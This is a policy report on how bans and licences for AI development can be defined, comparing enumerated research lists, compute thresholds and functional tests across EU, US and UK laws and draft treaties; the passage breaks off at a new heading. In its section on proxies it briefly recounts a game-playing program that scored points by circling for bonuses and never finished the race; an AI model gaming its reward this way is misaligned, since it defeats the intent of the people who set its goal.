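# How to define banned or licensed AI development: lists, thresholds and functional tests

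## What a ban or licence has to define

Developers train an AI model by running a program over a very large body of data and adjusting the program's billions of numbers until it performs well. A first, large run produces a general model, and further training (post-training) turns it into one that can write software, answer questions or work through a long task alone. Anyone with a copy of the model can train it further. A government that wants to ban part of this work, or allow it only with permission, has to define that part in writing. Lawyers call this definition the scope of the law, and this report calls it the "scope rule".

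In September 2026, members of the British Parliament and the US Congress put forward bills to ban superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans, though each bill has its own definition). The bills are part of what Perrigo (2026) called *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*. The British government will not back the British bill (Figueiredo 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*), and the American bills had not got past committee when The Standard published *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

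### Ban or licence, and of what

A ban makes an activity an offence for everyone, while a licensing requirement makes it an offence only for people without permission, so an authority looks at each applicant and can attach conditions. American law uses both. Under one Clean Air Act programme, chemical plants are among the listed categories of facility that need a permit once they emit, or could emit, 100 tons of a regulated pollutant a year. Facilities outside those categories need one at 250 tons. Lead in children's products is limited to 100 parts per million in any part a child can reach, and no permit allows more. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of California's governor, gives both examples.

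A ban needs a more precise definition than a licence. A ban that mistakenly covers a harmless project ends it, while a licensing rule costs the laboratory some legal fees and delays the project by some weeks before it gets its permit. Drafters can therefore define the scope of a licence more broadly, although a dangerous project that the definition misses does the same harm in either case. One law can also contain both. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the American bill, describes a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced development until a new regulator can review models.

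A ban or licence also has to define what it applies to. It could apply to a training run, which has a date and a size, or to a finished model, wherever it came from. It could apply to a research activity, in which case people may break the law even if their attempt fails. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, the British text, would treat the automation of AI research this way. Or it could apply to the developer, identified by staff numbers or revenue.

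The choice matters because the relevant facts become known at different times. A developer can estimate the size of a training run before it starts, because the run has to be budgeted for. Test results for the model exist only after training, and its effects on the public only after release. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that some duties are hard to impose on a developer who learns too late that they apply. This is a minor problem for a duty to publish a safety report but a much more serious one for a ban on development, because a test that can only be done after training can't be used to stop the training. Drafters can avoid this problem only by requiring developers to forecast what a model will be able to do, or to pause and test it during training.

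Rules that attach to the developer avoid the timing problem, but Bommasani and colleagues advise against the usual versions. A headcount test could miss small firms that build very capable models, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, and would cover huge companies in other industries that are only trying out AI. They also warn against letting a company alone decide whether a rule applies to it. An earlier New York AI law did this, and companies widely concluded that the law didn't apply to them.

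### Drawing the line

The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart imagined a rule banning vehicles from a park, and lawyers have argued about it ever since. A car is plainly a vehicle, but a bicycle, a toy car or an aeroplane may or may not be one. Hart called these doubtful cases the word's penumbra. His example also illustrates the main ways to define what a rule covers.

The park's owners could put up an enumerated list banning cars, vans and motorcycles. They could limit an input, such as engine size. The AI equivalent is a compute threshold, under which the law applies once a model's training compute passes a stated number. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The owners could also limit capability by barring anything able to go faster than 15 miles an hour. Similarly, an AI capability threshold applies once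 a model reaches a stated level of ability in testing. Or they could adopt a functional test, barring whatever would endanger or disturb other visitors and leaving the warden to judge. A functional test for AI depends on what a project is for, or on what the resulting system could bring about.

Presumably the owners want to prevent injuries, fumes or noise, and "vehicle" is an easily recognised proxy for those problems. A rule based on a proxy can cover too much or too little. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, calls such rules over-inclusive or under-inclusive, using terms from the legal theorist Frederick Schauer. If the owners were worried only about diesel fumes, the rule is over-inclusive because it also keeps out vehicles that don't burn diesel. It is under-inclusive if they wanted to prevent loud music, since anyone can still carry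 in a speaker by hand.

Real laws have covered both too much and too little. In 2011 Nevada passed the first American statute on driverless cars, which it defined as vehicles that use AI, sensors and satellite positioning to drive themselves without a human operator's active intervention. Commentators soon noticed that collision-avoidance systems, already common in new cars, fitted the definition. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* recounts that the legislature had to repeal the law and write another. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 was too narrow. It forbade placing nuclear weapons in orbit around the Earth, but the Soviet Union built a missile that entered an orbital path and came down before completing a circuit. The missile was lawful because an object that has not completed a circuit is not "in orbit", and it could reach the United States while evading the early-warning radars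 of the day. The Soviet government did not agree to a ban that named such weapons until 1979.

Whether a rule is over-inclusive depends on its purpose, which people can dispute. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that AI systems already in use have the traits the American bill would forbid. That makes the bill over-inclusive to someone who thinks the law should stop only a future machine, but someone who thinks present systems are already too close to that machine might say the law is working properly. Bommasani and colleagues advise legislators to settle the purpose first, then choose a quantity that matches it, and then consider practicalities.

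### Rules and standards

Some mismatch between a rule and its purpose is worth accepting if it makes the rule easier to follow consistently. Schauer's example is the road sign "Speed Limit 55", whose purpose is safe driving. Plenty of people drive safely at 60 and dangerously at 50, but drivers and police can follow the sign far more consistently than they could follow "drive safely".

Lawyers call a speed limit a rule and "drive safely" a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) analysed the choice between them in terms of cost and distinguished them by timing. Legislators give a rule its content before anyone acts, whereas a court gives a standard its content afterwards, when it decides whether what somebody did was unsafe. The length and detail of a law don't affect which it is, so a forty-page list of forbidden experiments and a one-line speed limit are both rules.

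Rules usually cost more to write, because somebody has to do the research and settle the hard questions in advance. Standards cost more to use, because each person who wants to obey has to guess what a court will decide, and then the court has to work it out. A law is written once but used in every case, so which option is cheaper depends on the number of cases. Suppose a rule costs $1,000,000 to draft and $1,000 per case to apply, while a standard costs $100,000 to draft and $50,000 per case to apply. The rule costs $900,000 more to draft but saves $49,000 per case, so it is cheaper overall from the nineteenth case onward.

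That arithmetic assumes that the cases are similar. If they vary widely, a rule needs a separate provision for each kind, and most of these provisions will rarely apply. A cruder rule would get many of the cases wrong. The usual advice is therefore to write rules for conduct that is frequent and uniform, and standards for conduct that is rare and varied. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to comply with the law when they can easily find out what it requires, which also favours rules.

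Only a few companies can afford the largest AI training runs, and the runs differ from each other, which favours a standard. A rule is better suited to further training of existing models, which happens constantly and in many places. Standards can work for important matters. The Sherman Antitrust Act makes any contract or combination "in restraint of trade" illegal, and American courts have spent more than a century deciding what that covers.

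Antitrust judges can break up a cartel after the fact, but supporters of a ban on superintelligence fear an event that no court could undo. A standard whose meaning is settled only after such an event is not much use. Licensing partly solves this problem, because the authority applies the standard to each project before work begins. But officials must then examine every project that needs a licence, including routine ones, and somebody still has to write the rule that determines which projects need one.

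### How a proxy drifts

A proxy that fits when a law passes can stop fitting later. The Institute for Law & AI uses the term "governance misspecification", which it borrowed from AI research, for a rule that relies unsuccessfully on a proxy. Researchers at OpenAI once trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points, assuming that points went with winning. The program learned to score more by driving in tight circles to collect the same bonuses repeatedly, crashing into other boats and never finishing the race.

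The closest legal parallel to a limit on AI training is the US export control on supercomputers in the 1990s, whose history *The Governance Misspecification Problem* traces in full. The control was meant to keep powerful computers away from countries that might use them to design missiles and nuclear weapons. It used speed as a proxy, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). (A compute threshold for AI counts total operations, not speed, but the logic is similar.) In 1991 a supercomputer was defined as any machine above 195 MTOPS. Foreign manufacturers were soon making ordinary machines that fast, so the limit hurt American exporters while doing little to keep such computers from anyone. The government raised it to 1,500 in 1994, 7,000 in 1996 and 12,300 in 1999, then three more times in 2000, ending at 85,000, more than 400 times the 1991 limit.

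This was tolerable for a while, because officials could change the limit when it was wrong. But by the late 1990s engineers could link large numbers of commercial computers, each below the limit, into a cluster that outperformed most supercomputers. No value of the limit could solve this problem, because the speed of a single machine no longer had much to do with what a buyer could compute. The government still kept the same metric until 2006. A law that only lets officials update the limit doesn't help when the metric itself is unsuitable, so Bommasani and colleagues recommend a power to replace the metric as well.

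AI adds a difficulty because developers work hard to do well on whatever tests are in fashion, whereas nobody invented clusters to defeat an export rule. *AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser et al., 2026) describes whole development pipelines built around benchmarks and safety audits, and argues that measures lose their value under this pressure. It criticises the usual response, which is to build a better benchmark once the old one stops being useful, for treating each failure as a local technical fault when the governance system itself helped to cause it.

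### Where ambiguity comes from

Whether a law covers a project can depend on how a word or phrase is read. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to obtain information from a computer "without authorization", which, read literally, covers sharing a password with a partner or looking at social media at work. Courts eventually settled on narrower meanings, but only after prosecutors had charged people who broke a website's terms of service. Many proposals for AI law likewise assume that the meaning of "frontier" is clear. A statute should usually define its terms, but the definition may also need interpreting. If "frontier" means highly capable general models with dangerous abilities, the law does not cover a dangerous model that is not "highly capable", and somebody still has to specify how capable a model must be to qualify.

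Parties can also agree on every word of a definition and still disagree about a measurement. For example, when a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one, a technique called distillation, they may disagree about whether the computation that went into the large model counts towards the small one's total. Bommasani and colleagues list this among the accounting problems that compute thresholds now face, and they expect rules to stall wherever the parties have not agreed how to measure. For tests of ability, the parties must also agree whose test to trust. Settling these disputes takes an agreed procedure rather than more definitions, and preferably an outsider who can repeat the measurement.

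A definition can also produce an absurd answer when its words are clear and the facts are undisputed, because the drafters had a different technology in mind. In 1992 Congress expected digital tape recorders to become a household appliance and wrote an elaborate law to make their manufacturers pay royalties. The law excluded recordings on computer hard drives. The Rio, an early MP3 player released a few years later, copied its music from a hard drive, so a federal appeals court held that the law did not apply to it. The judges saw that this would "effectively eviscerate the Act" but followed the plain wording. The law was obsolete less than six years after it passed.

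People who dislike the vagueness of a functional test often propose a numerical threshold instead. A threshold removes most arguments over words, but the parties can still argue about measurement, and a technology that nobody expected would probably escape a threshold more easily than a broad phrase.

### A test case

A hypothetical case is hard for all of the methods to handle. A laboratory downloads an openly released model, whose developer has published the trained weights for anyone to copy. The laboratory had no part in building the model, but uses 5×10²² FLOP to train it further so that it can run AI experiments on its own. The model can then choose a question, write the code, launch the trial, read the results and decide what to try next, without anyone approving the steps. The laboratory means no harm and wants to speed up its research.

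The training run is small, at one two-hundredth of the 10²⁵ operations at which the US House bill would start to call a system "advanced". A law might or might not also count the computation the original developer used. Nobody knows yet how good the model will be at its new task. But the aim from the start is clearly to build AI that improves AI, which is one of the things that supporters of a ban most want to prevent. Others would see a small laboratory adjusting a model that anyone can download.

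## Listing the banned activities

An enumerated list names each forbidden activity, so researchers can read it before starting a project. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence, perhaps for decades. Scher and colleagues want each member country to have an agency that knows the people whose work is close to being banned and tells them what the categories are. They expect most researchers to prefer a legal job to an illegal one. The agencies would also have fairly few people to inform, because Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical.

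A list should also be easier to enforce than a rule about consequences. A prosecutor has to prove only that the accused ran a listed experiment, not that it would have ended in disaster. The drafters also don't need to forecast what a model will be able to do. For that reason, Scher and colleagues, who would prefer a limit on ability, settle for a limit on training compute and a list of restricted research. They need the list because better methods make a compute limit less effective over time. They cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year.

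These advantages depend on the items being clear, and some kinds of item are harder to define clearly than others. Drafters have listed uses of a finished system, kinds of research, and project objectives.

### Banned uses

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, in force since February 2025, lists banned practices. According to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they include social scoring, the untargeted scraping of facial images, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company's lawyers can check a product against most of the list without measuring how capable the AI is.

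Two more entries took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). They cover AI systems that produce realistic sexual or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that produce child sexual abuse material. Because a ban on every system able to make such pictures would have covered many general image generators, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) forbids a company to put a system on the market in only two situations. Either the company intends the system for that purpose, or such output is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. A user breaks the law only by using a system to make the material.

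So although these entries are on a list, they contain tests of purpose and reasonableness. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), a law firm's note, points out that the practical question for makers of general image tools is whether their safeguards are adequate and whether they can prove it. The legislators also needed several hundred words of explanation to settle what the entries cover. For example, the ban on intimate images does not cover cartoons. Brightening an existing intimate photograph does not count as "manipulating" it, but exposing more of the person's body does.

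The new entries do not restrict development, and the regulation's preamble confirms that companies may keep developing the technical ability to generate images. This approach suits harms that occur when someone uses a system. People who think that creating a superintelligence would itself be the disaster have to list earlier activities, during development.

### Banned research

Article VIII of MIRI's treaty lists restricted research and has been published in two wordings. The broader is *Article VIII* on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, and the narrower is in a November 2025 paper by Scher and colleagues. In both, an international office sorts all restricted research into two classes, "Controlled" and "Banned". Governments must monitor Controlled research and open it to the office's review. Nobody may do, fund, teach, publish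 or host Banned research. Neither wording says how the office should decide between the two classes, so a researcher whose topic is on the list can't tell from the treaty whether she may continue. She can ask the office, which is responsible for answering such questions.

The website's version restricts any improvement to the "methods used to create frontier models" that would make models more capable or make AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use. It sets no minimum size. The word "frontier" may not limit the restriction either, because *Article II*, which holds the definitions on the same website, defines the whole phrase as the broad set of methods used in AI development. Its examples range from model architecture to the choice of training data, and it has no separate definition of a frontier model. On a literal reading, a hospital scientist who finds a quicker way to train a program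 that detects tumours has done restricted research. A prosecutor could argue for that reading, although the drafters probably didn't intend it, since it would make the word "frontier" redundant.

The website's version also restricts all research into AI "paradigms beyond machine learning". Its definition of AI includes any computational system that performs tasks requiring planning. The restriction therefore arguably covers research into timetabling trains with hand-written logical rules, which hardly anyone expects to lead to superintelligence.

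Scher and colleagues restrict only research that would "materially advance toward ASI" or undermine verification of the treaty. ASI, or artificial superintelligence, here means AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Their list includes improvements to training methods that would "significantly" increase capabilities towards that level or "dramatically" reduce the computation required. The article also covers research on other paradigms, but only if it meets the same condition of advancing toward ASI or undermining verification. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, is exempt if it doesn't advance general cognitive capabilities.

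| Project | Website wording | November 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|
| A data filter that makes training a leading model 1% cheaper | Covered | Probably not covered |
| A rule-based method for timetabling trains | Arguably covered | Exempt as a specific application |
| A training method designed for home computers | Covered | Covered if it would allow ASI development outside monitored facilities, or if its designers optimised it to evade the compute limits |
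| A better way of prompting a finished model | Outside the item on training methods | Unclear |
| A more efficient AI chip | Covered | Covered |

The paper's wording spares much more ordinary science, but it relies on imprecise adverbs such as "significantly". Twenty-three techniques that each make training 5% more efficient would together make it about three times as efficient, which is a year's progress at the historical rate, yet none of them looks significant alone. Scher and colleagues are worried about this slow accumulation, and they write in their commentary that the ban would need to cover all research that might make AI more efficient to train. A government could quote the commentary to support a strict reading or the article to support a loose one.

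The two lists also differ in whether they are complete. The website's version restricts research that meets "any of the conditions below", so anything else is legal until the office changes the list. In the paper, restricted research "includes" the listed items, so unlisted work is restricted too if it would materially advance towards ASI. This is why the prompting example is unclear. The paper's item on methods mentions only training, but its commentary also mentions the algorithms that developers use to run a finished model, and a large enough advance in those would satisfy the opening words. In effect, the paper's Article VIII is a functional test with examples. That may well be the better design, but it gives researchers less warning of what is restricted than a list is supposed to provide.

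### Banned objectives

ControlAI's British bill lists objectives, which Clause 6 calls "ASI precursor accelerants". These are technological or scientific aims that would make ASI significantly more likely or more feasible if achieved. The bill defines an ASI system as one that can seriously damage national security through its ability to overpower or get round the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police. The Home Secretary must include automated AI research and development in the list and may add other objectives.

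The bill defines that entry as the objective of enabling AI systems, "acting with material autonomy", to carry out AI research to a substantial extent. Six items spell out what the research includes:

- choosing hypotheses, architectures, training methods or experiments
- designing, building, training or testing AI systems
- collecting or generating data to improve them
- designing the feedback and rewards that shape their behaviour
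- running research or engineering projects from end to end
- designing or making specialised hardware and computing infrastructure

The listed items cover most of an AI laboratory's daily work, so they narrow the entry very little. Its scope depends almost entirely on the word "autonomy".

An entry of this kind lets the police act early, because a person can pursue an objective long before any model exists. Anyone who intentionally does the work faces up to life in prison, and a company faces a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. To use the defence available to individuals, a person must establish that they did not intend to take part, had no reasonable way of knowing that they were doing so, and took all reasonable steps to stay out of it. The same work also counts as facilitating the development of ASI, which is a separate offence. People charged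 with intentional facilitation cannot plead that they meant to produce benefits or that the work was an adjunct to other research.

### How much work "material autonomy" covers

Under clause 6 an AI system acts with material autonomy when two things are true. It determines or "materially influences" the objectives, agenda, designs or methods of the research, and no human specified or approved these "in advance of each material stage". (The subsection also refers to itself where it plainly means the one before, a slip that a parliamentary committee would presumably fix.)

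The bill does not define a stage, so it can be unclear whether an AI agent has acted with material autonomy. Suppose a researcher asks an agent to find out why a training run keeps failing, then leaves for a few hours. She sets the objective, and the agent chooses the methods. If her request counts as approval for the whole job, the agent does not act with material autonomy. If each experiment it designs is a material stage, it acts with material autonomy several times while she is away.

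Clause 6 also has no rule about how much attention an approval requires. Under clause 5, which covers dangerous capabilities, an AI system can count as acting "independently" even with a human involved, if that person's part is "nominal or perfunctory". Clause 6 has no such wording, and a court might conclude that Parliament left it out deliberately. A manager who approved forty research plans without reading them would then have kept the project legal.

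OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, gives an idea of how much work depends on how the list is read. OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded at 79% of assignments to monitor a training run, 35% of assignments to launch one, and 25% of assignments to write code for the systems that run finished models. These are ordinary tasks at an AI company, and most of them fall under one of the six items.

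On the narrow reading, almost none of this work involves material autonomy because a researcher assigned each task, while on the broad reading the bill covers every task in which the agent chose its own method. The share covered on the broad reading could exceed 46%, because that figure counts only successful tasks, and an agent that picks a bad method and fails has been just as autonomous. The figure also describes only the tasks that researchers chose to hand over, not all of OpenAI's research. OpenAI warned that changes in those choices may explain part of the rise, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026).

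Some evidence supports the narrow reading of what agents do now. In a September report under the same title, OpenAI found that people still set the research priorities and that high-level planning was a minimal part of the agents' output. More than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. But "materially influences" is a much lower bar than setting priorities. Infobae reports that researchers on GPT-6.2 Astra, the model OpenAI released in November, worked out some of its ideas by talking with Codex, the company's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another had the main idea himself but could not get it to work well until Codex suggested a change. That looks like material influence on a design, so the clause would cover it unless a researcher had approved it beforehand.

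The timing of that approval could matter a good deal, because clause 6 requires specification or approval beforehand. Anthropic calculated that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, meaning that it could do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Supervision during a task, or careful review afterwards, does not satisfy clause 6, so a company with good human oversight might still fail to meet the requirement.

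The wording could also cover people who are trying to find out how dangerous automated research is. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published by AI as Normal Technology, a team based at Princeton gave agents the research questions of two unpublished AI papers, a budget of thousands of dollars and six days to work alone. The original authors reviewed the resulting papers and rejected both. The agents had proposed some impressive directions but quickly dropped them based on poor data. Still, they chose their own directions for six days without approval, and clause 6 doesn't require the research to be good. The experimenters could answer that they meant to measure automated research, not enable it. In Britain, a jury might have to decide whether giving an agent money, computers and a research question counts as enabling automated research.

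The entry is still useful, and it is clearest for developers who announce what they are building. OpenAI, for example, wants to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. A project with that stated goal is close to the listed objective however often its agents succeed. The entry is least clear for developers whose tools gradually take over more of the research.

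### A list of permitted techniques

MIRI's draft also has a list that works the other way round. Scher and colleagues would have the treaty's technical body keep an "AI Technique Whitelist", and any training run above 10²² operations could use only the techniques on it. American and Chinese inspectors would check the code at the data centre and would have to approve the run in writing before it began. (Above higher limits the treaty bans training altogether.)

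A technique that nobody has considered is legal under a list of banned techniques and illegal under a list of permitted ones, because it appears on neither. A list of permitted techniques therefore shifts the burden from officials, who would otherwise have to spot a new danger and ban it, to the developer, who has to get the new method onto the list. Inspectors need only recognise that a method is new, rather than judge how powerful it is. Scher and colleagues would treat a novel method in a monitored run as evidence that somebody had done restricted research.

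This closes the gap that worries people most about lists, but it also delays new techniques that make models safer, because they have to wait for the same review as techniques that make models more capable. A developer who wants to show that a new method is harmless will also need to experiment with it, and those experiments may be restricted research under Article VIII. The draft allows exceptions for activities such as safety evaluations and medical technology, which would help in some cases.

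Another difficulty is deciding how finely to divide the techniques. A whitelist that includes "reinforcement learning" (training by trial and reward) permits a large family of methods, including many not yet invented, but if it lists only exact procedures, even a routine adjustment counts as a new method. Scher and colleagues partly address this by having the technical body approve a set of small modifications before each run, though somebody would still have to decide which modifications count as small.

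### Keeping a list current

A list of banned items can include only what somebody has thought of. The AI Act came into force in August 2024, and its ban on systems that produce sexual images without consent took effect 28 months later, after such systems were in widespread use. A late entry is still useful for that sort of harm because it can protect people the systems have not yet harmed. But supporters of a ban on superintelligence can't count on being able to add a missing entry after the first harm occurs.

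AI research also advances in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, cut the computation needed for training by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to around two years of ordinary progress. Google researchers introduced it in 2017 to translate between languages. A list drawn up in 2016 would not have included it, and it might have qualified for the exemption in MIRI's paper as research on a specific application.

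The usual remedy for an outdated list is to let officials update it. MIRI's draft lets the head of the technical body redraw the boundary of restricted research at once in an emergency, and the British bill lets the Home Secretary add objectives with Parliament's approval. These powers are a reasonable way around slow legislatures, but they depend on officials hearing about discoveries in time. Scientists usually learn of new methods from publications, which a ban on publishing would stop, so MIRI's draft has each country set up a secure channel for reporting accidental discoveries. A company that had secretly found a large and valuable improvement would have reasons not to report it through this channel. Frequent updates also weaken the case for having a list, since researchers can't rely on a text that may change next month.

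### The lists and the test case

The laboratory in the test case uses 5×10²² FLOP to further train a downloaded model so that it can run AI experiments without anyone approving the steps. Nothing in Article 5 of the AI Act applies to this work. The website's version of MIRI's list may not cover the training either if the laboratory uses only well-known methods, because training a model differs from improving training methods. But once the model starts looking for improvements, its experiments are restricted research under that list.

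Under the paper's wording, the laboratory could argue that its work is exempt because "scientific discovery" is an exempt application and AI research is a science. The exemption doesn't apply if the work advances general cognitive capabilities, but nobody will know whether it does until the model has been running for some time. Deciding in advance whether the work is exempt therefore still requires a prediction, which a list was supposed to make unnecessary.

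MIRI's whitelist would apply because the run is above 10²² operations. But the whitelist covers methods, and the laboratory may be pursuing its unusual aim with ordinary methods. Inspectors could still refuse to approve the run, but they would be relying on their own judgement of the project rather than on the list.

The British bill comes closest to a clear answer. The laboratory's objective is the one that the Home Secretary must list, and the model chooses its own questions and methods without anyone's approval. The laboratory's staff would be committing an offence from the first day of the project, whether or not the model was good at research. The simplest way for them to avoid the offence would be to have someone sign off the model's plan before each experiment, and clause 6 does not require that person to read the plan.

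## Setting a limit on training compute

A compute threshold applies to training runs based on how much compute they use, whatever their methods or purpose. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* presents the threshold as a substitute for a limit on ability, which nobody can test until a model exists. Supporters of a threshold don't claim that the size of the training run is what makes a model dangerous.

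The size of a training run is known before it starts. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, base a legal case for thresholds on this fact and several others. More compute generally produces a more capable model, every developer needs it, and officials can check the total afterwards. Compute is also expensive. MIRI estimates that a run of 10²⁴ operations costs around a million dollars, so a run of 10²⁶ would cost about a hundred million at the same rate. A high threshold therefore exempts nearly all universities and small companies.

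With a compute limit, a company can learn that a law applies to it without waiting for test results. Under New York's new law, the State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a company becomes a "frontier developer" once it starts training a model on which it "intends to use" more than 10²⁶ operations.

### Counting the operations

A common estimate of training compute is:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

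Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the short pieces of text or other data that it learns from. Running a model on one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Then working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter.

A model with 10¹¹ parameters (100 billion) and 1.5×10¹³ training tokens (15 trillion) therefore takes about 9×10²⁴ operations, just below the 10²⁵ at which the EU's AI Act imposes its heaviest duties on developers. If the developer used a finished model of the same size to write 10¹³ of those tokens, at two operations per parameter per token, that would add 2×10²⁴ operations. The total would then be 1.1×10²⁵, which is over the limit if the writing counts as training. It counts under the AI Act, because the preamble includes "synthetic data generation" in the total.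 New York's law mentions the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications", so lawyers could argue either way about text written before the run began.

The formula also gives a wrong answer if someone uses the wrong number of parameters. The Chinese company DeepSeek built R1 on a model that has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. That model was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Using 37 billion parameters, the formula gives 3.3×10²⁴ operations, close to MIRI's figure of about 4×10²⁴ for R1. Using all 671 billion gives 6×10²⁵, which would wrongly put the model over the European limit.

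Developers can instead estimate training compute from the hardware, and the European Commission (2025) allows both approaches in its guidelines. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the running time, and the fraction of top speed they actually reach. MIRI seems to have left out that fraction when it calculated that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would need 730 days to reach 10²⁴ operations. By the same arithmetic, they would need about a week to reach 10²², where monitoring begins under its treaty. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so both figures are right only if the chips always run at full speed. At 40% of full speed, which is more typical of real training, the chips would need 18 days to reach 10²² and five years to reach 10²⁴.

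### Duties, licences and bans

Most of the limits now in law trigger paperwork. The European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10²³ operations and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. (In its first draft, the Commission suggested 10²², according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025).) The developer of such a model must document it and comply with copyright law. Above 10²⁵ operations, the EU's AI Act presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk", and the developer must also assess and reduce dangers such as loss of control.

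A company that modifies somebody else's model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. The European Commission's *General FAQ* calls this a high threshold that most fine-tuning will not reach. If the company can't be expected to know or estimate the original's training compute, the threshold is instead a third of 10²⁵ for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* says that a company that exceeds the threshold has to document only its own changes, unless the original model posed a systemic risk, in which case all the systemic-risk duties apply.

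California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026 (Broadband Breakfast, *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*, 2026). It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of its requirements apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). A smaller company over the compute threshold has to publish only a high-level report on its model, while a larger one must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the law as a way to produce evidence for later policy.

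New York and Illinois have adopted the same 10²⁶ line, but neither law is in effect yet. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Illinois's law starts the same day, but its framework and audit duties don't begin until 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Congress could still override all three states. A bipartisan draft from June 2026 would bar states for three years from regulating how companies build AI, as Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports.

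The RAISE Act comes closest to a licence. A large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the regulator's costs. But the statement lists the company's owners, addresses and contacts, so the requirement is closer to registration than to a test of the developer's competence.

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S.2938, 2025) would ban anyone from giving outsiders access to a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations without taking part in a federal testing programme. A company that took part could still train such a model and use it internally, however badly the tests went. Violations would cost at least $1 million a day. By mid-2026 the bill was still in committee and had two cosponsors, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*.

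Several draft treaties ban training itself. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Four of them set a compute limit: MIRI's treaty and the proposals by Al Ramiah and colleagues, Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre, all from 2025.

| Rule | Operations | What it triggers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²³ | Documentation and copyright duties | Applies since August 2025 |
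| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Presumption of systemic risk, with duties to assess and reduce it | Applies since August 2025 |
| EU guidelines, modified models | One third of the original's compute | A developer's duties for whoever made the change | Published July 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Public reports, plus a risk framework for large companies | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Similar duties, plus a disclosure statement for large companies | From January 2027 |
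| Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ | Similar duties, plus yearly outside audits for large companies | From January 2027, audits from 2028 |
| S.2938 | 10²⁶ | No release without joining federal tests | In committee |
| MIRI's treaty | 10²² | Advance approval and monitoring | Draft |
| MIRI's treaty | 10²³ | Ban on post-training | Draft |
| MIRI's treaty | 10²⁴ | Ban on training | Draft |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | Ban on training | Proposal |
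| Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | 10²⁵ | Licence | Proposals |
| Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | 10²⁷ | Ban on training | Proposals |

The lowest and highest bans differ by a factor of a thousand, though all these drafters want to prevent much the same catastrophe. Miotti and colleagues, like Aguirre, would also limit how fast a computing cluster may run. A cluster running at Aguirre's cap of 10²⁰ operations a second would reach the banned total of 10²⁷ in 116 days. At Miotti and colleagues' cap of 10¹⁹, it would take more than three years, so the speed limit would probably constrain a developer long before the total did.

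### What goes into the total

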